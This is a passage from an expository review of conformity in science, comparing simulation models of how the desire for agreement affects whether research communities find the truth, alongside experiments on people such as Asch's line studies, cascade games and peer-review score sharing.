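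Zollman also found that, even where conformity lowers accuracy, some ways of reducing it don't help.

### People who shade their opinions

A speaker choosing between two claims must either say what she believes or contradict it. When opinions are numbers, such as forecasts of economic growth, she can move part of the way towards her colleagues. Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity*, model people who do this. Each person starts with a true opinion x and states

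s = (1 − δ)x + δq

where q is the average of what her neighbours state, weighted by how much she listens to each of them. The number δ measures her conformity. If her true opinion is 100, her neighbours state 40 and δ is 0.5, she states 70. Someone with δ = 0 is honest, and someone with a negative δ exaggerates her differences from the others. After each round of discussion, people replace their true opinions with a weighted average of their own opinion and what the others stated. They don't try to work out who was shading, or by how much.

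If everybody is connected, directly or through others, and opinions settle down, the group reaches a consensus in which true and stated opinions are the same. A member's influence on that consensus is proportional to (1 − δ) × w, where w is her centrality, a measure of how many people listen to her and how much others listen to them in turn. If everyone is equally conformist (has the same δ), the factor 1 − δ cancels out, and the group reaches the same consensus as it would if everyone were honest, though it may take longer. For example, if two people give each other's statements weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the gap between their true opinions shrinks to 40% of its size in each round when both are honest, but only to 60% when both have a δ of 0.5.

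Conformity changes the consensus only when some people conform more than others, and it does so by moving influence to those who conform less. Whether this makes the consensus more accurate depends on who knows more. Buechel and colleagues treat the starting opinions as unbiased but noisy estimates of some true value, and measure accuracy by the expected squared error of the consensus. They work through an example with three pairs of people.

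| | Influence if both are honest | Variance of starting opinions | Who conforms | Expected squared error if both are honest | Expected squared error with conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.8 and 0.2 | 6 and 4 | Second member, δ = 5/9 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Second pair | 0.6 and 0.4 | 8 and 7 | First member, δ = 2/3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Third pair | 0.5 and 0.5 | 6 and 3 | First member, δ = 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.0 |

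In the first pair, the better-informed member already has too little influence, and her conformity halves it to 0.1. In the third pair, the worse-informed member conforms, so his influence falls from a half to a third and the consensus improves. In the second pair, the first member has too much influence when honest and too little when he conforms, and the expected squared error is the same either way. The first pair could have done much better if the other member had conformed instead. If he had a δ of 5/6 and she were honest, his influence would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and the expected squared error would fall to 2.4.

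Buechel and colleagues derive a general rule from this. More conformity from one member improves the consensus if her influence times the variance of her starting opinion exceeds the group's expected squared error. So people with more influence than their knowledge justifies should conform more, and well-informed people with little influence should conform less. The rule also applies to very large groups, whose consensus gets arbitrarily close to the truth as they grow only if nobody keeps a fixed share of the influence. A prominent person whom everyone listens to would normally prevent this, but the group can still converge on the truth if she conforms almost completely.

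In this model, scientists who conform less have more influence, whether or not they know anything. A dissenter persuades the others by repeating her opinion while they drift towards it, whereas in Mohseni and Williams's model she persuades them because they infer that she must have strong evidence.

### Why the models disagree about conformity

Weatherall and O'Connor attribute the difference between Zollman's results and their own to what researchers can share. Copying the majority helps in Zollman's model because it pools independent evidence that people have no other way to combine. Researchers who see one another's data have already pooled it, so copying only gives them a reason to ignore the result. Weatherall and O'Connor also don't assume that researchers' initial opinions are usually right. They have in mind new practices such as hand-washing, which most physicians at first rejected,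 so a majority vote would only have confirmed the rejection.

Even with good starting opinions, a vote combines evidence crudely because it ignores how strong each person's evidence is. Suppose three people each have independent evidence about a claim, which makes it 55% likely for two of them and only 5% likely for the third. The majority favours the claim by two to one. If the three shared their evidence, and had no opinion before seeing it, they would think the claim about 7% likely.

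Conformity does not always help when people hear only opinions, though. In Mohseni and Williams's model they hear nothing else, and conformity still makes the community worse at finding the truth. Listeners in that model already use each declaration as evidence, so they gain nothing when a speaker also shifts what she says towards her neighbours' views. In Zollman's model, people can learn from others only by copying them. Their first statements are also honest, so they convey people's evidence before the copying starts, whereas Mohseni and Williams's speakers conform from their first statement. Much of the benefit in Zollman's model is therefore closer to informational influence, because each person treats the majority's view as a clue to the truth, though without reasoning about it in those terms.

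A more recent simulation shows how much the result depends on people having evidence to pool. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error from rewards. As in Mohseni and Williams's model, a weight α divides each agent's reward between being right and matching its neighbours. An agent gains 0.1 for a right answer, loses 0.2 for a wrong one and gets nothing for staying silent, with similar rewards for matching. Any private evidence an agent has is fixed at the start.

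On a network of 37 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, some conformity raised the number of agents giving the right answer partway through a discussion. Agents that cared only about truth tended to stay silent while they were unsure, and conformity gave them a reason to answer. They were usually right when they did answer, so the gain came from more agents answering. Accuracy fell sharply once α dropped below about 0.3 on a network of 1,000 Bluesky users interested in machine learning, and below about 0.45 on a network of 475 accounts from the US Congress. More of the agents also declared the opposite of what they believed. To keep the amount of information per neighbourhood comparable, Seier and colleagues gave a private signal to only 14% of the agents in the Bluesky network and 8% in the Congress network. They suggest that agents without a signal guessed at once to match somebody, and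 that these guesses drowned out the informed ones.

Seier and colleagues also tried to estimate how conformist real people are. Agents trained with α = 0.2 divided their attention among neighbours much as the Bluesky users divided their likes. This evidence is indirect, since people can have many reasons to like one person's posts more than another's. The same method also failed to reproduce the pattern in the Congress network.

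The idea that communities reach the truth in the long run is harder to reconcile with the bandit results. Weatherall and O'Connor conclude that it is not robust across modelling choices, because conformity can hold their communities in false beliefs permanently. The results differ mainly because evidence about both claims keeps arriving in Mohseni and Williams's model, whatever people believe or declare, whereas in the bandit model evidence about option B stops once nobody uses B. This can happen even without conformity.

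Some of Weatherall and O'Connor's communities fail even though evidence keeps arriving. The five researchers who use A, each with one outside neighbour on B, all know that B is better, but none will switch first. They lack someone who acts truthfully on that knowledge, and one such researcher would not be enough. If one of the five ignored the others and used B, each of the remaining four would have three neighbours on A and two on B, and with k = 0.1 they would keep using A. If a second did the same, the last three would each have two neighbours on A and three on B, and they would switch too. One honest declaration can transform opinion in Mohseni and Williams's model because the listeners lack information, whereas these researchers already know that B is better and need more neighbours who use it.

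How reassuring the theorem is about a real dispute therefore depends partly on whether evidence about the unpopular view keeps coming in while it is unpopular. For example, a hospital can record deaths under its present practice whatever its doctors think, but it can record how patients fare under a new treatment only if some doctor is willing to use it.

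## Which simulation results survive a change of assumptions

Modellers of conformity must decide how approval works, who hears what, and how much better the better option is. They usually choose by convenience or plausibility, without measurements of real scientists. A result therefore deserves more confidence if it also appears when other modellers choose differently.

### Counting heads or measuring proportions

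In Weatherall and O'Connor's formula, every agreeing neighbour adds the same amount, k, so nine colleagues press on a researcher three times as hard as three. Fazelpour and Steel object that psychologists have found no such pattern: pressure seems to level off once a majority passes a certain size. They use this payoff instead:

u(A) = (1 − κ)p + κs

Here p is the researcher's estimate of A's success rate, and s is the proportion of her community, counting herself and her neighbours, that used A in the last round. The conformity weight κ runs from 0, where she follows only her beliefs, to 1, where she follows only popularity.

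Using proportions changes less than the objection might suggest. In a group of ten who are all linked, each extra supporter of A raises the proportion s by a tenth, whether she is the second or the ninth, so the pressure still doesn't level off. The two formulas differ mainly when some people have more neighbours than others, and Weatherall and O'Connor had already found that proportions gave essentially the same results. Neither pair simulated pressure that does level off.

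But the two weights are on different scales. If all ten researchers used A in the last round, a researcher with Fazelpour and Steel's payoff will switch to B only if she thinks it is better by more than κ/(1 − κ). With Weatherall and O'Connor's payoff, she must think it is better by more than 18k. A κ of 0.1 therefore creates about as much pressure to conform as a k of 0.006, far below the k of 0.1 that did so much damage in Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations.

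Fazelpour and Steel asked whether mixing social groups, such as ethnic groups, weakens conformity. They assumed that people want to match only members of their own group, and that the presence of outsiders reduces the pressure to conform, whatever the outsiders choose. In a community of ten with two groups of five, s can therefore never exceed 0.5. They simulated complete networks of ten with κ between 0 and 0.1. Conformity made it less likely that everyone ended up using B, in both mixed and uniform communities. Mixed communities did better than uniform ones when κ was small and worse when it was larger.

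The size of the barrier explains both parts of this result. The table shows how large an advantage a researcher must see in B before she will use it, if everyone in her own group used A in the last round.

| κ | All ten in one group | Two groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00625 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 0.0125 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.056 |

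Suppose B's true advantage is 0.01. At κ = 0.0125, a researcher who knows the true rates stays with A in the uniform community but switches to B in the mixed one. At κ = 0.025 and above, she stays with A in both, and the mixture becomes a disadvantage because one group can settle on A while the other settles on B, as Weatherall and O'Connor's cliques did.

Fazelpour and Steel's preprint gives two figures for B's advantage. One note puts the success rates at 0.5 and 0.51, and another mentions a difference of 0.1. The advantage was almost certainly 0.01, because 0.1 doesn't fit their results. An advantage of 0.1 would exceed every barrier in the right-hand column, and also the highest barrier in a community of three and seven, which is about 0.08. Everyone in a complete network sees data on both options, so people on A would learn that B was better and switch. No split between the groups could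 then last, yet Fazelpour and Steel found that such splits cancelled the benefit of mixture as κ rose.

Those splits also allow polarisation under more conditions. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, a complete network can't polarise because everyone sees the same data and is under the same pressure. Fazelpour and Steel's researchers also see the same data, but each cares about the approval of only some of the people she learns from, a case Weatherall and O'Connor had left to later work. So a field can stay divided even if everyone in it reads everyone else's results.

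At low κ, a single outsider was enough to improve a community's performance. She has nobody else from her own group to conform to, so she can keep testing whichever option she thinks is best, and the others see her results. Fazelpour and Steel add that dissenters in a mixed community are freer to act on their opinions, and the dissenters' trials can persuade people who had accepted the majority's choice.

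### Distrust needs a separate model

People may also rely too heavily on information from members of their own group. Fazelpour and Steel simulated this without any reward for agreement. Researchers in the model multiply data from the other group by a trust factor w between 0 and 1. If w is 0.1, a thousand patients treated by an outsider count as a hundred.

Moderate distrust helped complete networks, because a misleading run of results no longer swayed everybody at once. The benefit was largest when the two groups were the same size. Very strong distrust (w = 0.005) was worse than complete trust. In rings, where information already travels slowly, distrust helped little or not at all.

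Mixture therefore helps in one simulation by slowing the spread of evidence and in the other by weakening the penalty for dissent. No single conformity weight could represent both, because a distrustful researcher will correct her view given enough data from people she trusts, but more data may not help a researcher who already has the right opinion and fears disapproval.

### When like-minded clusters help

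Tight groups can polarise a community, but they can also protect a good idea that most people reject. *Challenging the Consensus* (Heydari Fard 2025) studies the second possibility with a model that does contain conformity. A solution consists of ten yes-or-no choices whose effects depend on one another, so there are many solutions that no single change can improve. Forty agents sit on a grid with four neighbours each. An agent copies a neighbour who has a better solution. If no neighbour has one, the agent tries changing one of its own choices.

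In Heydari Fard's model, the majority starts with a solution worth 0.290, and a minority of 20% starts with one worth 0.619. Agents judge solutions with a formula based on Fazelpour and Steel's, with κ = 0.5. This κ is five times the highest value Fazelpour and Steel tried, but the difference between the two solutions is about 33 times the difference in their model. A unanimous group can outweigh an advantage three times the actual one in Heydari Fard's model, and eleven times the actual one in Fazelpour and Steel's at κ = 0.1.

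The whole population adopted the better solution in 25% of runs when the minority was scattered at random and in 88% when its members sat together. Heydari Fard explains the difference by comparing scores. A scattered minority member with no neighbours who agree scores 0.5 × 0.619, or about 0.31. A majority neighbour with three like-minded neighbours scores 0.5 × 0.290 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.52, so the minority member gives up the better solution. Inside a cluster, a minority member whose neighbours all agree scores 0.81, and one at the edge with three such neighbours scores 0.68.

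Without the conformity term, a scattered minority had a reasonable chance of persuading the others, so a minority needs to cluster mostly because of conformity. Clustering made almost no difference while the majority was still looking for a solution, and it didn't help minorities whose solution was worse. Clustering also made agreement much slower.

The cluster's ability to grow may depend on how agents compare scores. In Heydari Fard's example, an agent seems to judge a neighbour's solution by the neighbour's score, which includes the neighbour's bonus for agreeing with its own neighbours. Agents in Weatherall and O'Connor's model instead work out what they themselves would gain by switching. Suppose a majority member scores 0.52 and its one minority neighbour scores 0.68. By Heydari Fard's comparison, it should copy that neighbour. But it would then agree with only one neighbour, and its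 score would fall to 0.43 at most. Agents who anticipated this would not switch, so the cluster would survive without spreading. The finding that clusters protect minority solutions therefore looks more secure than the 88% success rate.

### Models that copy without conforming

Several newer models produce herds without rewarding agreement. In *Tolerance for failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity*, Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy call some of their agents "conformist", but they mean that these agents readily learn from others who are doing better. The agents explore a landscape with two hills, which stand for two valuable lines of research, and the group succeeds by finding and working on both.

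Earlier modellers found that a mixture of "mavericks" and "conformists" did best, and credited the group's diversity. Sulik and colleagues point out that two mavericks who never copy and eight conformists who always do have the same average independence as ten people who each work independently a fifth of the time. They compared mixed groups with uniform groups that had the same average, and found no substantial difference. The benefit came from moderate average independence, whether everybody had some or a few people had a lot.

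Diversity did matter once agents tolerated some failure before changing direction. On fairly rough landscapes, this tolerance greatly improved the performance of mixed groups made up mostly of copiers, but did nothing for uniform groups. On smooth landscapes, it made mixed groups perform worse. The simulation therefore supports some independence in general, but a division into rebels and followers only under particular conditions. It can't show the effects of normative influence because it doesn't model agents as seeking approval.

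Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, also leave approval out of their model. Their simulated scientists, between 20 and 200 of them, copy theories that appear successful. The scientists collect data about an artificial world, and their theories are small neural networks they fit to the data. They can check a theory only against data they have collected, while Louis and Dubova can check it against the world itself. The scientists overrated their theories even when they didn't copy each other, and more so when the world was complicated.

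Across 2,301 runs, when scientists had a stronger preference for successful-looking theories, the community's worst theories tended to be better (a correlation of 0.36) and its best theories tended to be worse (−0.57). Average theory quality barely changed (−0.05). Scientists who studied the same part of the world also came to make much more similar predictions. A community can therefore lose its variety and its best theories even when every member is trying to follow the evidence.

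Louis and Dubova searched for the social habits that would make theories look as successful as possible, and found that a few scientists then had most of the influence. The inequality was 0.69 on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (complete concentration), within the range of 0.63 to 0.80 that they found for citations in five real fields. They note that many other things make citations unequal. Still, if copying success can produce this much concentration, a field in which everyone builds on the same few people may contain no conformity bias, which makes the bias harder to recognise from outside.

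*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) distinguishes between scientists telling each other what a theory predicts and telling each other how strongly they support it. Its agents choose between two historical theories of burning. One holds that a burning substance releases "phlogiston" and loses mass, and the other that it takes up oxygen and gains mass. In one experiment, 24 agents favoured phlogiston until the evidence changed, after which four saw the new evidence clearly and twenty saw it only faintly.

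When agents shared their support for each theory, the twenty switched almost completely to oxygen. When agents shared only predictions, or nothing, the twenty had not done so by the end of the 600 rounds. They switched even more slowly when agents shared only predictions than when they shared nothing, though sharing predictions made their forecasts a little more accurate. The switch was probably slower because each agent used the shared predictions to update both theories, so phlogiston came to fit the new evidence too.

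Hallgren and colleagues' model has no conformity either. In each round, agents move their support 2% of the way towards their neighbours' average, which resembles informational influence. The averaging worked because agents reported their support honestly and the best informed were right. If the four informed agents had publicly supported phlogiston to win approval, the other twenty would not have received the reports that changed their minds. Hallgren and colleagues list motivated reporting among the model's omissions.

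### What an idealised simulation can establish

Some philosophers doubt that such simple models can teach much about real science. Defenders often say that the models give "how-possibly" explanations, which show how something could happen without claiming that it did. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, reply that showing that something is possible may be worthless on its own. They quote a parody by the economist Pfleiderer, in which a model that leaves out liver disease, drunk driving and lost jobs implies that people should drink alcohol all day. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but nobody could use it to predict what would happen to a real drinker.

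Frey and Šešelja ask modellers to test a result by varying the numbers in the model and replacing its unrealistic assumptions. They did this with Zollman's finding that rings identify the better theory more reliably than complete networks. In their version, work on the better theory becomes more successful over time, so everybody eventually finds it, and they measured how long this took. The ring lost its advantage if scientists either waited ten rounds before switching to a theory that had overtaken their own or treated two theories as equally good when the theories' estimated success rates were within 0.1 of each other.

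They then adapted the model to the history of research on stomach ulcers, where doctors abandoned the correct bacterial explanation for about thirty years. They kept only runs in which some scientists started on each theory, and left out the rule about near-equal theories because it never produced a wrong consensus. In these runs, communities in a ring spent less time agreeing on the wrong theory than communities in a complete network. So a result that fails in general may still hold in a particular case, and a historian can judge whether it does only by knowing the case.

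Frey and Šešelja don't model conformity, but their changes to the assumptions matter for the conformity results. In complete networks, conformity seemed to help by slowing the community down. If sharing data quickly doesn't harm cautious scientists, conformity has little left to improve there.

Caution may also reduce the harm that conformity appears to do. In the setting that Weatherall and O'Connor describe most fully, B is better than A by 0.05. A scientist who ignored differences of less than 0.1 would never leave A, even if she knew the true rates and cared nothing for approval. The harm done by conformity is the difference between how a community does with and without it, and this difference would be smaller if the community often stayed on A even without conformity.

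Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, takes a milder view and grades explanations by how much is known about the conditions under which a result occurs. The weakest kind, called "epistemically opaque", shows that something could happen but not in what circumstances. A causal how-possibly explanation specifies the circumstances, although they may not exist in any given field. A how-actually explanation also establishes that they exist. Modellers can strengthen an explanation by testing a result's robustness and by using real data, such as the size of a community or who communicates with whom.

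Šešelja reports that Mayo-Wilson and Zollman think plausible assumptions and simplified historical examples are enough when a model is meant only to illustrate a possibility. Aydinonat and colleagues, whose approach Šešelja adopts, would judge a model together with the later models that vary it.

Conformity research has moved some way up this scale. Modellers can now name two conditions for a lasting mistake: researchers care more about the approval at stake than about the difference they see between the options, and nobody independent enough speaks up or tries the alternative. But the simulations don't measure how much real scientists value approval, so this remains at most a causal how-possibly explanation.

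Fazelpour and Steel add that if a real effect appears only under certain conditions, a good model should produce it only under those conditions. They give the example of diversity, which research on real teams links to better performance mainly on complex tasks. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, conformity does less damage when one option is plainly better, which counts in the model's favour by this standard.

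### Which results stand

Weatherall and O'Connor describe their results as sensitive to network structure, and their broad lesson is that conformity is generally harmful. Other modellers have reproduced this result most widely. It holds whether the pressure to conform depends on the number or the proportion of people who agree, whether communities are uniform or mixed, and whether people share data or only opinions. Conformity is also harmful in Heydari Fard's very different model, where it stops a scattered minority from spreading a better solution.

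These confirmations are not fully independent. Fazelpour and Steel started from the same bandit model as Weatherall and O'Connor, and the better option is the same for everybody in all the models. Zollman's model of opinions and the simulation by Seier and colleagues also include cases where conformity helps. The claim that conformity does harm is therefore best supported where researchers can already see one another's evidence or infer it from what others say.

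Consensus with private disagreement is nearly as secure. Both teams that added approval to the bandit model found it, and agents in Seier and colleagues' model also declared things they didn't believe. It can't appear in Heydari Fard's model, because the agents there have no opinions separate from the solutions they use. How often it occurs is less certain, because Weatherall and O'Connor's figure comes from one value of k, one success rate and one kind of network.

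Polarisation depends on whose approval people want. It requires cliques in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, but Fazelpour and Steel produced it in complete networks by giving people separate groups to please.

Ring networks do well under conformity in two models built on different principles, one by Weatherall and O'Connor and the other by Mohseni and Williams. This advantage has better support than the one Zollman found without conformity, which disappeared when Frey and Šešelja made the scientists more cautious. But the advantage under conformity requires new evidence to keep arriving, which does not happen in Zollman's model of opinions.

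The reported benefits of conformity are the least robust results. They appear only under special conditions, and the gain in complete networks probably disappears if scientists are cautious enough not to give up on the better option too soon.

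## Experiments and historical cases of conformity among people and scientists

Modellers mostly choose a conformity weight by assumption, but psychologists and economists have tested people's preference for conforming since the 1950s. They have shown that people will sometimes give an answer they can see is wrong in order to match a group. The strength of this preference among scientists making decisions about their own work is less clear, because most subjects were students and most tasks were trivial.

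### A group that gives the wrong answer

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) describes a test of 123 male college students. Each student sat in a group of seven to nine and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy because each wrong line was off by at least three quarters of an inch. But everyone else in the group was working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line. The student sat near the end of the row, so he heard nearly all of their answers before he spoke.

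People who compare the lengths of lines without group pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch's students gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of the rounds in which the rest of the group did. About a quarter of them never went along with the group's wrong answers, a few did nearly every time, and most conformed about as often at the end as at the start. Weatherall and O'Connor give everybody in a simulation the same conformity weight, which leaves out these large differences between people. Mohseni and Williams's model is closer to Asch's results because its speakers range from truthful to conformist.

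When Asch interviewed the students afterwards, they gave different reasons for their answers. Some who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, which is informational influence. Others thought the group was copying its first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. A few yielded so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. Some of those who held out had come to believe that the majority was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw. The 36.8% therefore includes yielding for several different reasons. Asch also found that everyone who yielded underestimated how often he had done so.

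Asch also varied the number of people giving the wrong answer:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's errors (%) | 3.6 | 13.6 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 31.2 |

The errors level off after three or four opponents, which Weatherall and O'Connor's head count can't reproduce. In Mohseni and Williams's formula, one opponent exerts as much pressure as fifteen, because every neighbour disagrees in both cases. Fazelpour and Steel's formula comes closest to this levelling off because it also counts the researcher's own last choice. If she chose B and all *n* others chose A, the pressure towards A is proportional to (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is 0 for one opponent, 0.5 for three, 0.75 for seven and 0.88 for fifteen.

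When one other person answered correctly, Asch's students made only a quarter as many errors, and none of the formulas accounts for this. In Weatherall and O'Connor's complete network of ten, one ally lowers the barrier to choosing B only from 18k to 14k. The students' errors also fell, to 9%, when a lone dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's. Asch's groups lost most of their influence once they were no longer unanimous, so the models may underrate the effect of a single open dissenter.

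The ally's help did not always last. In one series, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and the students' errors rose abruptly, to about the level of students who had faced a unanimous group throughout. When the ally instead left the room for an appointment, errors rose less.

### Replications in other countries and decades

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments that used Asch's line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants gave the majority's wrong answer 29% of the time, with individual experiments ranging from 0% to 60%. In the experiments that copied Asch's procedure most closely, the average was 25%. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries where people put more weight on the group than on the individual.

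In the American experiments, participants conformed more when the lines were harder to tell apart, and less when the majority belonged to a group they did not identify with. The second finding supports Fazelpour and Steel's assumption that people mainly want to match their own group. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* reports that Ušto and colleagues later studied political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, who also conformed more when the majority came from their own group. In that study, 59% of the students conformed at least once.

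Bond and Smith also tested for normative influence by comparing experiments in which the majority heard the participant's answers with experiments in which it did not. If people conform mainly to avoid disapproval, they should conform less when the group won't know their answers. Bond and Smith expected this but found no significant difference. Only 14 of the 133 experiments kept the answers from the majority, so Bond and Smith could easily have missed a moderate effect.

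The comparison also has a flaw, which *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* describes. Researchers usually have one group answer publicly and another privately, so chance differences between the groups can hide an effect. A participant who writes her answer while everyone else speaks may also wonder why the experimenter is treating her differently. The comparison has not confirmed that normative influence caused the errors in Asch's experiment, though the task is so easy that this is a natural explanation.

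Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 210 students at the University of Bern and analyzed data from 202 of them. Each student sat with five helpers and always answered fifth. The helpers gave the wrong answer in six of the ten rounds. Franzen and Mader paid every student 20 Swiss francs for taking part, and paid about half of them, chosen at random, one more franc for each correct answer.

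Students without the extra payment gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, an average of 1.97 errors out of six. On one round 10% of them erred, and on another 47% did. Students who could earn a franc for each correct answer still gave the wrong one 25% of the time, an average of 1.47 errors. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

The payment allows a rough estimate of how much students valued agreement. Suppose a student is sure of the right line and has heard four people name another. If a success is worth one franc to her, then in Weatherall and O'Connor's formula she joins them only if k is above 0.125. That is higher than the k of 0.1 at which their simulated communities did little better than chance. Students who were unsure would have joined at a lower k. But this estimate comes from students who were among strangers and had only one franc at stake. A scientist's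 choice of method matters far more to her, and so does the approval of colleagues she will work with for years. This experiment can't show which of the two increases more.

Franzen and Mader then asked the same students five political questions, with the helpers answering first. They randomly varied whether the helpers said yes or no.

| Should this group have more power or freedom? | Yes, after helpers said yes (%) | Yes, after helpers said no (%) |
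|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27 | 3 |
| Trade unions | 72 | 29 |
| Employers' association | 44 | 6 |
| Citizens | 81 | 33 |
| Companies | 46 | 8 |

The average difference is 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader treat as a conformity rate close to the one for lines. But all the students heard the helpers before answering these questions, so the 38 points combine the effects of two opposite pushes, and each push may have moved students by only about half that. Franzen and Mader add that the students may have thought little about these questions before, and that people might resist more on matters they care about.

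Franzen and Mader also looked for traits that predict who conforms. People more open to new experience conformed less, but intelligence, self-esteem and the need for social approval had no reliable effect in the sample as a whole. If people conformed mainly to gain approval, one would expect those with a greater need for it to conform more. The researchers suspect their short questionnaires may have measured the traits poorly.

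### When accuracy matters more

In the bandit models, making success more valuable always weakens conformity. *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996) found that this holds in people for easy judgments but not for hard ones.

Open Textbooks' *The Importance of the Task* (2016) describes the experiment by Baron and colleagues. Participants saw a photograph of one person, then had to call out which of four people in a line-up it was. The person was perhaps wearing different clothes in the line-up. Two helpers answered first, and on the critical rounds both named the same wrong person. Baron and colleagues made the task easy by showing the photograph for five seconds and the line-up for ten, and hard by showing the photograph for half a second and the line-up for one second.

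Baron and colleagues varied the importance of the task separately from its difficulty. They told some participants that the test was an important measure of eyewitness ability and that the most accurate would win $20. They told others that it was only a pilot study and that their decisions didn't matter much. Franzen and Mader report 90 participants. On the easy task, the prize cut conformity by about half, from a level close to Asch's to 15%. On the hard task, participants who were told the test was important conformed more, and Baron and colleagues found this hard-task result again in a second study.

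The usual explanation is that the two tasks involve different kinds of influence. When people can see the answer, they gain only approval by agreeing with a wrong majority, and they give that up when being right is rewarded. When they can't see the answer, what two confident witnesses say is evidence, and people who badly want to be right will use it. Using this evidence made participants less accurate because the helpers were always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that the helpers were wrong.

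Other experiments with payments have had conflicting results, and the difficulty of the task explains some of the differences. Franzen and Mader describe an online experiment by Bhanot and Williamson, who showed 391 people the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions and paid them up to $3 for a correct one. Higher payments made people choose the popular answer more often, which is sensible if the popular answer is usually right. In a line experiment by Fujita and Mori, conformity disappeared when individuals earned money for their own accuracy, though only ten people were in that condition. Andersson and colleagues found that individual payments weakened the influence of others on predictions of stock prices, which are hard to judge, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

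Scientific research is more like judging a photograph seen for half a second than like comparing the lengths of lines. Researchers who can't tell which method is better, and who care a great deal about the answer, may rely more on one another as the stakes rise. To an outsider, this would look like a growing desire for approval.

### Experiments on cascades

Economists can separate the influence of evidence from the desire for approval more cleanly because they control what each participant knows. Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the marble game as an experiment in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Players drew privately from one of two urns, announced in turn which urn they thought it was, and earned money for being right. Cascades formed in most of the cases where it was rational to follow the earlier guesses.

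Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, kept the game but changed the rewards. When they paid each player for her own correct answer, cascades formed as before. When they paid everyone according to whether the majority was right, cascades became much rarer. This makes sense, because a player adds information to the group's vote, and may help correct the others, only if she reports her own draw. In a third version, meant to reflect proceedings in which people benefit when their reports agree with others', players earned more for matching the majority than for being right, and substantial cascades formed again.

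The third version reproduces in a laboratory the preference for agreement that Mohseni and Williams assume in their model. But Hung and Plott created that preference by paying for agreement, so their experiment shows how people behave when institutions reward conformity, not how much people value agreement when nobody pays for it. The second version suggests that a group can get more honest reports by rewarding its members for the group's accuracy.

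On the whole, people in these games don't conform too readily. Weizsäcker combined data from 13 cascade experiments in 2010 and found that players gave too much weight to their own information. They went against it only when the odds that it was misleading were better than about two to one, although doing so raises their expected winnings as soon as the odds are better than even. So the average player copies too little when others' choices carry real information, and a group of such players reveals more of its evidence than a group of perfectly rational players would.

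Goeree and Yariv (2015), in *Conformity in the Lab*, tested whether people follow others even when doing so gives them no information. Players chose between seeing a private signal about the right answer and seeing the choices of earlier players, which were uninformative because those players had seen no private signal. About a third of the time they chose to see the earlier choices, and most of those who did then copied them. This tendency was stronger when pay depended on the group's majority decision. When the stakes were five times higher, players still chose the uninformative social signal nearly half the time.

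This experiment comes about as close as any to isolating conformity bias as the models define it, because copying could not improve a player's chance of being right. Some players may still have misunderstood the game and thought the earlier choices were informative. Those players would have failed to consider where the others' opinions came from, which is different from wanting to agree but would have similar effects in a scientific community.

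Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2017), in *Social Change and the Conformity Trap*, tested a situation like that of the five researchers who all know that B is better but keep using A. Their players' preferences changed during the experiment, while each player remained under pressure to do what the majority did. Groups kept the old behaviour even after almost every member wanted to change and everybody knew it. Andreoni and colleagues call this a conformity trap. The experimenters built the pressure into the game, so the results support the models' account of what conformity does when it is present, but don't show how common it is.

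### Reviewers who see each other's scores

We can learn little about how experts judge research from experiments in which students judge lines. *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools reviewed 47 early-stage research proposals in biomedicine. Each reviewer scored proposals independently, then saw made-up scores attributed to other anonymous reviewers, in either the same discipline or a different one, and could revise their own scores.

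Many reviewers revised their scores. Women did so 13% more often than men, and women in male-dominated subfields were especially likely to. The most highly cited reviewers revised theirs 24% less often than the rest. Reviewers who had given a very low score seldom raised it.

In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied how 369 reviewers of 97 projects in two real funding competitions responded to other reviewers' scores. Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own lowered theirs by more than those who saw higher scores raised theirs. In their explanations, reviewers who had seen lower scores also paid more attention to a proposal's weaknesses. Sharing scores within a panel will therefore tend to lower the scores of proposals on which reviewers disagree, which probably include unconventional ones.

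These experiments remove most of the normative influence. The reviewers never met and did not know one another's names, so no colleague could reward them for agreeing or punish them for disagreeing. The remaining influence is largely informational, and it is reasonable to follow it to some extent. A reviewer who thinks one other reviewer is as reliable as she is should expect the average of their two scores to be more accurate than her own, so she should move her score about halfway toward the other. Because the other reviewers' scores were made up, the experiments can't show whether reviewers moved further than real scores would have justified.

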